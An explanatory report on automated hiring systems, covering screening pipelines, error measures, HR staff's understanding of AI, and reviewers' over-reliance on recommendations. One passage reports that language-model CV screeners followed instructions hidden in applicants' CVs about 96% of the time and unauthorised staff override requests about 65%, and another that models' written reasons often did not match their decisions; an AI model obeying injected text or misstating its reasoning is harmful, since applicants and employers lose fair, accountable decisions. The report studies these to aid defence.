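# Whether HR Staff Understand an Automated Decision System, and Whether Its Decisions Can Be Audited and Corrected

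## How an automated hiring decision is made and checked

In employment, an automated decision system is software that produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation used in a decision about a person. Employers use these systems mostly to sort job applications, and sometimes to evaluate, promote or dismiss employees. Some apply fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, while others use machine learning to derive a rule from examples. In either case, it matters whether the HR staff who use the system know where it fails, whether a competent outsider can later establish how it reached a decision, and whether the employer can correct both a wrong decision and its cause.

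Employers filter applicants mainly because there are so many of them. According to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), a job posting attracts more than 100 candidates on average. In *Resourcing and talent planning 2026*, a report from CIPD, the UK's professional body for HR, 58% of employers saw an increase in unsuitable candidates, while only 33% saw an increase in suitable ones.

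### From advert to rejection

Fabris and colleagues divide the hiring pipeline into sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (narrowing the pool), selection (interviews, checks and an offer) and evaluation (judging the people hired). *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) treats interviewing as a separate stage and notes that the boundaries between stages are not rigid. Most of the problems arise in screening, so this section follows one application through that stage.

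*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested CV screeners on 14 jobs, including one for a backend software engineer. That job requires backend experience, automated testing and two technical skills, REST APIs and SQL. Docker is a welcome but optional skill. Someone at the employer has to decide what goes on this list before any software can apply it.

An applicant's uploaded CV goes into an applicant tracking system, the database employers use to collect applications and move them from stage to stage. A parser extracts employers, dates, degrees and skills from the text and puts them into fields. The evaluating software then compares this information with the job's requirements. Its output might be "shortlist" or "reject", a score from 0 to 100, a checklist that marks each requirement as present, absent or unclear, or a ranking of several candidates.

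A rule turns applicants' scores into decisions. With a threshold, everyone above a set score goes forward. With a ranking, a fixed number go forward, for example the top 50, so an applicant's chances depend on who else applied. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers varied between 53 and 73 across four models. If a vendor replaces the model and the employer keeps the same threshold, different applicants may go forward even though the hiring criteria haven't changed.

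Finally a recruiter looks at the shortlist and picks people to interview. Everyone else gets a rejection, often without anyone having opened the file.

The data are then used to train the models that screen later applicants. These models often predict, for example, how long someone will stay in a job. Fabris and colleagues point out that employers can also use the same data to make dismissal decisions, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of 300 US HR leaders said software and algorithms would help them with layoff decisions that year.

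### Predictive models and language models

The older machine-learning tools are predictive models. A developer collects past applications and an outcome for each, which may be an interviewer's rating, a later performance review, or whether the person quit. An algorithm searches for the features that best predict that outcome, and the resulting formula scores new applicants. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) reports that candidates who fall below a minimum score are automatically rejected.

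*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies and concludes that they can. Machine scores agree with human ratings about as well as human raters agree with each other (a correlation of roughly 0.60). They predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests do, with a correlation of about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical corrections. That is respectable for personnel selection, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in measured performance, and 0.40 for 16%, so even a tool that performs this well will misjudge many individuals.

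A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not need a record of the employer's past hires. The employer or vendor puts the job requirements, some instructions and the CV into a prompt, and the model returns a judgement in the requested form. It can recognise the same skill when two applicants describe it in different words, whereas a keyword filter would miss one of them. It can also give written reasons, but Roy and colleagues found that these often did not match the decision.

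In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, but they know of no reliable statistics on this. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, while many results fell below 95%. Larger and newer models did better, so current ones may well do better still. The pairs were designed to be easy, and real applicants rarely differ so clearly.

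Estimates of adoption vary widely depending on who runs the survey and who answers it. The most useful one comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals. In its December 2025 survey, 27% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in recruiting, and 39% in organisations that used it anywhere in HR. The HR-wide figure was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees. The sample came from SHRM's own research panel and is unweighted. The recruiting figure includes writing job adverts and scheduling interviews, so the share of organisations that let software score applicants is presumably smaller.

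The US Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of American firms used AI in any business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. By contrast, Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools, reports in *AI impact on hiring 2026* that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment. That figure could include managers who have only once asked a chatbot to polish a job advert.

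### Who sees what, and who can change it

Four parties take part in a screening decision. The table gives the usual arrangement, which contracts and settings can alter.

| Party | Usually sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor: the company that builds or sells the system | The model, its test results, sometimes logs from many customers | The model, built-in prompts, default settings |
| Deployer: the employer or agency that uses the system | Job requirements, cutoffs, numbers advanced and rejected | Requirements, cutoffs, staff permissions, whether to use the system at all |
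| Reviewer: the HR employee who sees the output | Scores or rankings, and the files that reach the screen | The decision on a file, by an override (a decision that departs from the output) |
| Applicant | Their own application and the answer | What the application contains |

No party has all the information about an automated hiring decision. The vendor knows the model but often doesn't know which hires did the job well, while the deployer may know this but have no access to the model. An employer that writes its own prompts for a general-purpose model takes on much of the vendor's role, perhaps without realizing it.

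The last column also holds only if the software enforces the division of powers, which takes some engineering. In Roy and colleagues' proposed design, a recruiter may ask for an assessment or an explanation, but only a designated administrator may waive a requirement. Without such controls, unauthorised staff requests to change a decision succeeded about 65% of the time, and instructions that applicants had hidden in their CVs succeeded about 96% of the time. Explicit permissions and a clear separation of CV text from instructions cut those rates to 1% and below 6%, respectively.

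### Where a wrong decision comes from

The software engineer might meet every requirement and still be rejected because the parser dropped the line about SQL or read three years of experience as one. In that case, the model's score was reasonable for the data it received, but the data were wrong.

A decision can also be wrong when the data are fine, because the employer set a wrong rule or target. The employer may have required a degree that the job does not need, or bought a model trained to predict the ratings of biased supervisors. In both cases, the software does exactly what its specification requires. Amazon's retired recruitment tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", falls somewhere between a data problem and a wrong target. Kazim and colleagues discuss it as a case of bias in the data, but if a tool's target is resemblance to past hires, correcting the records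 of those hires will not remove the bias.

A model error is a bad output from good data and a sound rule. Two of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two CVs less than half the time when it came first in the pair. Some errors favour the applicant. When the researchers deleted evidence for required skills and asked the models to mark what was missing, detection rates ranged from 26% to 87% across the models.

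The reviewer can also make mistakes, by rejecting someone the system rightly recommended or by accepting a bad recommendation. The second mistake is known as automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite other available evidence against it. Overriding the system does not necessarily improve decisions. Roy and colleagues cite work by Hoffman and colleagues (2018) that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter job tenure among hires.

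The engineer gets the same polite email in all of these cases, but the employer needs to fix each one differently. Correcting a misread date helps one person, whereas a needless degree requirement has probably turned away many other applicants, and retraining the model won't remove it.

### A thousand applicants

An example shows why such errors are hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 are qualified, meaning that a careful assessment would find them able to do the job. The system advances 250 people, 150 of them qualified.

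| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advanced | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Rejected | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified: 150 / 250 = 60%. Recall is the share of qualified applicants who advance: 150 / 200 = 75%. The remaining 200 − 150 = 50 are false rejections, qualified people whom the system screened out, and they lie among 750 rejected files. (A vendor could also advertise 85% accuracy, since 150 + 700 of the 1,000 outcomes are right. Rejecting everybody would score 80%.)

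If a recruiter then reads the whole shortlist with perfect judgement, she removes all 100 unqualified people and precision rises to 100%. Recall stays at 75% because the 50 qualified people who were rejected are not on the shortlist. Someone would have to read the rejected files to find them, and only one file in 15 belongs to a qualified person.

The shortlist also doesn't show whether the system rejected any qualified applicants. She can use it to work out precision, but recall depends on how many qualified people applied. With the same shortlist, the system would have missed nobody if 150 qualified people had applied, and three quarters of them if 600 had.

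Precision also tends to fall as recall rises. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) compared two screeners on 1,000 simulated applicants, 500 of them qualified. A keyword filter reached 90% precision and 52% recall, with 239 false rejections. Software that matched meaning instead of exact words cut false rejections to 51, raising recall to 90%, but its precision was 61%. A recruiter who judged the two by their shortlists alone would prefer the keyword filter.

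The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), engaged with more than 30 employers and found that they used automation most often in early filtering, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a law firm commentary, observes that many will have assumed a recruiter's review of the shortlist counts as meaningful human involvement. That review comes too late for applicants the system has already filtered out.

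### Understanding, audit and correction

If one of the 50 complains, a reviewer who knows that the parser mishandles certain CV layouts will think to compare the original file with the extracted fields. Otherwise, the reviewer will see a low score and confirm it. But staff can learn about such a weakness only if someone has already examined rejected files, which requires decision records: the stored inputs, system version, settings, output, human action and reasons for each decision.

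Accurate records depend on staff understanding the system. If a reviewer misreads a score of 60 as a 60% chance of success, the reason she records will mislead later auditors. Correcting errors requires both records and understanding, because the employer must notice an error and trace it to the parser, the rule, the model or the reviewer before it can fix the cause and look for other people affected. The fix also changes the system, so what staff had learned about its weaknesses may no longer hold, and auditors need to know which version handled each applicant.

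An employer can use an offline test to check the system, or the people and procedures around it, before anyone complains. The test uses past, constructed or copied cases, and its results aren't used to make decisions about real people. For example, Castleman and colleagues tested models on pairs of CVs. The researchers had written the difference into each pair themselves, so they knew the right answers in advance.

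## What HR staff need to understand about the system

An employer can also test its staff on cases with known answers, but first it has to decide what they should know. "Understanding the limits of AI" is too vague to test. A recruiter who says she understands the system might mean only that she can use its dashboard. To help an applicant whose CV has two columns, she needs to know that the system garbles that layout.

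The table divides this understanding into seven pieces of knowledge, each with a question that has a checkable answer.

| What to know | Question an HR employee should be able to answer | Mistake that follows from not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| The target | What outcome does the system predict, and who recorded it? | Reading "resembles people we used to shortlist" as "will do the job well" |
| The validation sample | Did anyone test it on applicants for this kind of job? | Trusting scores for nurses from a tool tested on sales trainees |
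| The score | Of past applicants who scored about 60, how many were qualified? | Treating a gap of two points as a real difference between two people |
| The errors | Does it more often reject good applicants or advance weak ones, and which groups lose out? | Checking only the shortlist when the worst errors are among the rejected |
| The ignored inputs | Does the system read the cover letter? | Assuming that the score already allows for a career break explained there |
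| The last update | What changed, and when? | Correcting for a weakness that has gone and missing a new one |
| The override | May I advance someone below the cutoff, and how do I record it? | Treating a recommendation as a ruling, or waiving a requirement without authority |

### The seven questions in practice

The quality of a score depends on the outcome the system learned to predict. Many models learn from past hiring decisions, which Campion describes as sometimes careless. Recruiters may skim 100 applications, pick a handful to interview, and study only those closely. The model still learns from all 100 as though someone had carefully considered every rejection.

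HR staff may know more than the developers do about what the system is meant to predict. *Can HR adapt to the paradoxes of artificial intelligence?* (Charlwood and Guenole, 2022) describes a field study by van den Broek and colleagues of a multinational company developing a tool to hire graduates. The developers wanted to use only data and leave out what the company's experts knew about the jobs. The experts objected that nobody could then say what good performance was, and they got their way.

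A system validated on one group of applicants may not be accurate for another. Campion advises employers to evaluate a vendor's generic product rather than assume it is accurate. He also notes that an interview-scoring model needs training on the questions the employer asks. Charlwood and Guenole give the example of a candidate with a speech impediment in an automated video interview. The system has little basis for scoring her if its training data included nobody like her.

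A score is calibrated if it matches actual outcomes, so that about 70% of the applicants who score 70 turn out to be qualified. Many scores only rank applicants and are not probabilities. Even the ranking can be hard to interpret. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) examines dashboards shown in HR software vendors' advertising. On one of them, the top-ranked candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below. The screen showed no reason for this, so a recruiter could not have told whether the ranking was sensible or a fault.

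Users can also misread the uncertainty a system shows. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) reports on a workshop where 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers saw a design that listed candidates with uncertain scores separately. One participant pointed out that users might mistake the model's uncertainty for a trait of the candidate.

HR staff usually use the impact ratio to see which groups lose out. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70, below the customary warning line of 0.8. The ratio is easy to read backwards. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the same way, but later gives the belief that a high ratio means a fair algorithm as an example of a misunderstanding. That belief is roughly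 right under the paper's own definition.

A low ratio between two groups' pass rates doesn't show whether the system is biased in the sense that industrial psychologists use. As Charlwood and Guenole explain, a test can predict job performance equally well for two groups and still pass fewer people from one of them. An HR employee who knows this will ask whether the criterion causing the gap matters for the job, which is a better question than whether the software is "fair".

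*Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 recruiters and HR professionals, in which the topics in the remaining rows of the table come up repeatedly. One recruiter searched for Python developers and got a top match who had used Python only as one of several scripting languages, because the tool matched the word regardless of context.

Systems can also change as people use them, without an update from the vendor. Another recruiter kept "liking" candidates from Google until the tool showed him only candidates from Google, and he had no precise way to undo this. A recruiter who shared her employer's account with co-workers avoided voting on candidates because she worried about changing the matches they would see.

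The recruiter with the Google problem also described an override. He once skipped a compulsory assessment for a strong candidate and asked the questions himself, and he later called that candidate the best hire he had made. One success is weak evidence for overriding in general, but he could do it only because he knew the option existed.

### Self-ratings and tests

The easiest way to find out what staff know is to ask them. On self-rated AI literacy scales, people mark how far they agree with statements such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level". *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that a 2024 review by Lintner identified 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings.

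Objective tests measure AI literacy with questions that have right answers. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) gathered 282 multiple-choice questions for *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, many from earlier tests and online courses, then revised them and cut them to 107. They tried these on 514 German-speaking adults and produced a 51-question test covering topics such as recognising AI, applying it, and generative AI. A later short version has 12 questions, and the median adult answers 8 correctly.

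Several studies have given the same people both a self-rating scale and a test. A correlation of 0 between the two scores would mean they are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 would mean they match perfectly.

| Sample | Correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge |
|---|---:|
| 120 German-speaking adults | 0.21 |
| 514 German-speaking adults | 0.04 |
| 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.05 |
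| 288 Taiwanese teachers | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| 70 HR employees and job seekers, about one dashboard | 0.26 |

Verí pooled the three German-speaking samples and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). The exact figure is not very reliable. All three studies come from one research programme and use the same family of self-rating scales. The largest has 77% of the weight, and its reported correlation and p-value are inconsistent at its full sample size. Without that study, the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which includes strong correlations in both directions.

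The study of teachers is better evidence, because a different team tested them with different instruments. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) based both the self-ratings and the test on the same framework, so a mismatch in subject matter is less likely to explain the weak correlations between them. Measurement noise doesn't explain them, because correcting the highest correlation, 0.24, for the imperfect reliability of both scales raises it only to about 0.3.

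Scores on the tests also correlate much more strongly with each other than with self-ratings. Verí reports a correlation of 0.58 between scores on Markus and colleagues' test and another objective test. In a separate study by Jin and colleagues, a 20-question test of generative AI knowledge predicted people's performance on tasks with a generative AI system better than their self-rated proficiency did.

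If an employer sends its least confident staff on a course, its choice will therefore be almost unrelated to how much they know. It will also overlook staff who are confident but wrong. Zhang and colleagues identified 43 teachers who overestimated themselves and 59 who underestimated themselves. Their paper is unclear on whether earlier AI training helps. According to the results section, overestimation appeared only among teachers with such training, but according to the discussion, it was milder among them than among teachers without it.

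Self-ratings are more useful when they ask about habits. Verí describes a 13-item scale that Lau and colleagues developed in six studies with 1,341 people. Its items cover, among other things, whether people verify an AI system's output. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. An employer could reasonably ask reviewers how often they open the original CV, although a log of opened files would be better.

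### Predicting what the system will do

General tests don't measure whether HR staff understand the system their employer uses. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions is which classroom task suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied. A recruiter could get every such question right and still not know whether her employer's system reads cover letters.

A prediction task tests knowledge of the particular system. Staff see an application with the output hidden and predict what the system will decide. They can also predict whether that decision will be wrong, which is harder and more useful. For example, someone may know that the system always rejects applicants with a gap in employment without realising that many of them are qualified.

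The scoring has to account for guessing. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the system rejected 750, so an employee who predicted "reject" every time would be right in 75% of cases. The system made 150 errors, so an employee who always assumed it was correct would score 85%. A fair test would include equal numbers of advanced and rejected applicants, and of right and wrong outputs, or compare each employee's score with these baselines.

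Some evidence supports tests built around the job. Verí cites Bogart and colleagues' study of US Navy robotics training, in which a realistic work scenario revealed more about applied AI literacy than generic tests did. But prediction tasks have to be written for each tool, and a score for one tool doesn't show how well someone understands another. Verheyden and colleagues found no validated questionnaire on fairness measures and had to write their own. They suggest putting short questions into the software, such as whether the overall fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results worsened.

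### What HR staff have shown they know

Kalff and Simbeck's online experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany is the largest test of HR staff among these studies. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade union movement, funded it. The managers first rated their own AI literacy. They then looked at a dashboard ranking applicants and answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about it, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills".

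Each manager then saw a second version with one of three explanations added. The first listed the features that influenced the ranking, the second showed what would have changed the result ("What if?"), and the third described the system's general ranking criteria. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the explanation was added. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

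| Self-rated AI literacy | Important features | "What if?" | Ranking criteria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Random guessing among three answers would give 1.67 correct answers on average, so most groups did only moderately better than chance. On the plain dashboard, the managers who rated their literacy highest did worse than those who rated it lowest in all three columns. Every type of explanation still raised the average ratings of qualities such as the dashboard's trustworthiness and comprehensibility. The list of ranking criteria raised these ratings but lowered the number of correct answers.

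Kalff and Simbeck point out that the group with the one large improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, had started unusually low, so part of the gain may be a return to a normal score. Everyone also saw the plain version first, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an explanation from practice or fatigue. The researchers don't state how they recruited the managers, so the averages may not hold for German HR managers generally.

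Verheyden and colleagues tested 35 HR professionals and 35 job seekers recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions before and after carrying out tasks with a dashboard that showed how a job-matching system treated different groups of invented candidates. The questions asked for facts, predictions of how the dashboard would respond, and explanations in participants' own words. The median score was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards, and the HR professionals, analysed separately, made no significant gain.

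The HR professionals understood the dashboard no better than the job seekers did, but they seemed more at ease with it. Two of the 35 HR professionals described feeling overwhelmed, compared with 16 of the job seekers. Across both groups, how well people felt they understood the tool correlated much more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their tested understanding (0.26).

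Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that fared worst on a characteristic of their choice, and their test scores did not predict who would succeed. The dashboard displayed the worst results prominently, so people could find them without knowing what the measures meant. This is encouraging for simple monitoring, but a well-designed screen wouldn't help an HR employee decide which measure matters or explain a gap to a rejected applicant.

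The recruiters Li and colleagues interviewed had taught themselves about the tools from webinars and online material, and understood them by analogy with the music service Pandora or the dating site eHarmony. Such an analogy helped one recruiter see that his votes trained the system. But missing a good candidate matters more than missing a good song, and recruiters, unlike listeners, may have to justify what the system left out.

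Some of the interviewees worked in organisations with much more expertise. A vice-president of recruitment said that psychologists and lawyers had to approve an assessment before her company would spend money on it. But she said the recruiters who then had to work alongside a new screening chatbot did not understand how it worked. One manager chose a score threshold partly to preserve the productivity gains, and an analyst at another company said that people rarely reviewed the lowest-scoring candidates. A trained psychologist warned against using the scores as a hard cutoff at all.

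These interviews took place between June and September 2020, before recruiters had ChatGPT, and the researchers had little success reaching large companies. The interviews show that such gaps in knowledge occur, but not how common they are.

Recent surveys are larger but mostly measure how much AI is used. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites SHRM surveys in which the share of US organisations using AI for HR tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. In a survey reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 36% of 1,725 respondents used AI for HR purposes at least weekly, while 26% never did. These figures don't show how well staff understand the tools, because someone who uses a tool daily may know its faults well or may have stopped looking for them.

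None of these studies tested a representative sample of HR staff, so we can't estimate from them what share of the profession could answer the seven questions. They do show that HR staff can feel well informed and still be mistaken, which is reason enough for an employer to test its own staff.

### What vendors' documents can teach

A vendor may supply a model card, a validation report and instructions for use. The model card summarises the model's purpose, training data, performance and known failures. The validation report presents evidence that the scores relate to the job. The instructions explain how to set up and operate the system and what checks people should make. In good versions of these documents, HR staff would find answers to the questions about the target, the validation sample and the ignored inputs. A log of changes would cover updates.

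Developers can list the features a model uses and the weight it gives each one, even for neural networks, whose inner workings people can't inspect directly. Campion thinks an HR manager could understand such a list in a couple of hours, even if it contained thousands of text features. In one study he cites, a model measured leadership partly through phrases about leading a group, a class, a board or a military unit. An HR manager who saw these phrases could ask how the model would score someone who ran a family business and described it in other words.

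But a list of features doesn't give an error rate, and a vendor's error rate may not hold at another employer. The earlier system advanced 75% of qualified applicants and 12.5% of unqualified ones. With 200 qualified people among 1,000 applicants, 60% of its shortlist was qualified. If another employer had only 40 qualified people among 1,000 applicants, the system would advance 30 of them and 120 of the 960 others, so only 20% of the shortlist would be qualified. The shortlist would be much worse than the validation report suggested, even if the vendor's figures for the two groups were accurate.

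The documents also can't cover the employer's own decisions, such as the cutoff, the added prompts and who may override a rejection. The vendor may not know how its customers use the output. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of recommendations from the assessment company pymetrics, says its researchers did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations in final decisions. If the vendor built its product on another company's model, it may also lack information about the training data or the latest change. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that AI supply chains make existing gaps in knowledge worse.

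Many recruiters will see only the system's interface. Kalff and Simbeck examined advertised dashboards and found that most did not label their results as coming from AI. Measures such as an employee's predicted risk of leaving appeared without further explanation. These were promotional images, so the actual products may include more explanation.

### Who should know what

Charlwood and Guenole want HR professionals to learn the principles of computation, statistics and critical thinking, and to take part in designing the tools. They argue that developers need HR's knowledge of jobs, and that people who accept a system's recommendations without question lose their own expertise. They also think HR staff should accept some personal responsibility for the systems their organisations use. They are making an argument more than reporting a finding, and they acknowledge that they had little evidence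 on how AI worked in HR practice when they wrote.

There are good reasons not to put the whole burden on recruiters. Participants in the *Humble AI* workshop said hiring leaves little time for detailed reviews. Kalff and Simbeck's results suggest that giving staff more information can reduce their understanding. Even a recruiter who knows a lot of statistics can't work out the target or the validation sample from the scores.

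Campion asks for less technical skill. He writes that when an employer buys from a vendor, the employer's staff need to ask the right questions and understand the answers at a basic level, and that an outside consultant can check the product fairly quickly. He considers knowledge of personnel selection more important than knowledge of machine learning, partly because vendors may be technology experts who know little about hiring or employment law. But under US federal guidelines, a vendor's assurances don't establish that a tool is valid, so the employer can't leave that question to the vendor.

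Both positions leave the employer responsible for judging the tool, and they differ mainly in how much of the technical work HR should do itself. Charlwood and Guenole also want HR's professional bodies to set standards for suppliers, including data sheets that document where a model and its training data came from.

The evidence suggests dividing the seven questions according to who can answer them. The vendor should disclose what the system predicts, the validation sample, the inputs, the measured error rates and every change to the system. If it won't disclose what the system predicts, training recruiters won't make up for that. A specialist, whether an employee or a consultant, should check calibration and errors on the employer's own applicants, and HR should say whether the predicted outcome resembles good work in the job. The reviewer then needs a short account of what the score means,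 what the system misses, what has changed lately and what she may override, followed by a test on real examples. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether this knowledge helps her catch mistakes.

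## Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

A reviewer who knows that the system garbles two-column CVs may still reject an applicant whose two-column CV scored 42. Knowing about a weakness helps only if she remembers it while reviewing the CV and has the time and confidence to act on it.

The reviewer usually sees the score first. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who sees a score of 42 is likely to look for something in the CV that explains it, and most CVs contain something that would.

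She also has little time, and most of her checks change nothing. If the system is right in 95 cases out of 100, she has to check 20 files on average to find one mistake. After a few hundred files, skipping the check will seem reasonable to her.

Experience won't necessarily correct a reviewer's judgment. If she advances a weak candidate, an interviewer will probably notice, but if she confirms the rejection of a strong one, she will hear nothing more about it. After a year she may know a good deal about the system's undeserved high scores without having learned anything about its undeserved low ones.

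In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes the problem of effort with a small model. A recruiter sees a recommendation and can either follow it or make an effort to find out whether the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and making the effort reduces her payoff by C, which is less than ½. If the recommendation leaves her believing that the candidate is good with probability P, she makes the effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range she is already sure enough to decide without it.

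Suppose C is 0.10. If the AI leaves her 85% sure, going along is worth 0.85 and checking is worth 0.90, so she checks and gets the decision right. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, going along is worth 0.95, so she stops checking and gets one decision in 20 wrong. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though her choice is sensible given the effort checking takes. Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always reveals the truth, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. If recruiters often make mistakes even when they check, the employer loses less when they stop.

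### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output. Automation bias is one cause, and missing information is another. If the parser drops a line about SQL and the reviewer can see only the parsed fields, she accepts a wrong score with no evidence against it. Showing her the original CV would help, but telling her to be more sceptical wouldn't. Under-reliance means overriding a right output, and it can come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm.

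Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of case apart, covers both mistakes. It needs two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that she overrides. From these we can calculate her sensitivity, d′, and her criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

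The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.60) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.20) ≈ −0.84. A reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones therefore has d′ ≈ 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 and c ≈ −½(0.25 − 0.84) ≈ 0.29.

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. At d′ = 0, she overrides both equally often. The criterion (c) measures how readily she overrides outputs, whether right or wrong. A positive c means she leans towards accepting them, and a negative c towards overriding them.

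The table compares four reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, 150 of them wrong, the same error rate as in the earlier example.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | d′ | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overrides 60% of wrong and 20% of right outputs | 90 | 170 | 26% | 1.09 | 230 |
| Overrides 26% of outputs at random | 39 | 221 | 26% | 0 | 332 |
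| Has the same d′ of 1.09 but overrides only when very sure | 22 | 14 | 4% | 1.09 | 142 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 150 |

An employer that looked only at override rates couldn't tell the reviewer with insight from the one who overrides at random. A rate of 4% is just as ambiguous, because it could come from someone who reads every file and overrides the system only when very sure, or from someone who hardly looks at the files.

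The table also shows that even a perceptive reviewer can increase the total number of errors. The reviewer with H = 0.60 corrects 90 mistakes but introduces 170, because she sees many more right outputs than wrong ones. Overrides reduce total errors only if H/F is greater than the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. Her H/F is 3, and the ratio is 850/150, or about 5.7. She would improve on a system only if it were wrong more than a quarter of the time. With the same sensitivity, even the best criterion would reduce the total by only about eight errors.

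This calculation counts all errors equally, and an employer may not want to. If most of her overrides move rejected applicants forward, a mistaken override adds an unnecessary interview, while a correct one keeps a qualified person from being turned away. Finding one more qualified applicant might be well worth two unnecessary interviews.

Calculating H and F requires cases with known answers, such as files with deliberately planted errors. The hiring studies below don't report d′ or c, although Dell'Acqua's results allow a rough estimate.

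### How far recommendations sway reviewers

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They analysed the choices of 528 Americans recruited online, most of them not recruiters. The choices covered 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

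For each occupation, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the CVs belonged to white men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers had checked that these four CVs were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so each choice showed a preference.

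Participants first chose candidates without recommendations, then with balanced, moderately biased and extremely biased recommendations in random order. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences that three real language models showed in a separate screening test. The extreme recommendations favoured only one group. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked two white candidates.

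| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Participants measurably resisted only extreme bias, and only slightly. People who called the recommendations poor still followed them in some conditions. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than when they chose alone. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI made a significant difference.

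The experiment is good evidence that recommendations influence people, but it doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong, and following one didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. The bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations, and someone who saw each level of bias for only one vacancy had little chance of noticing it. A reviewer in a real company who judges files one at a time could also miss such a pattern, however carefully she reads each file.

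Some participants may not have read carefully. In 345 of 2,300 trials, they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers removed those trials, along with others affected by a mistake in the displayed recommendations.

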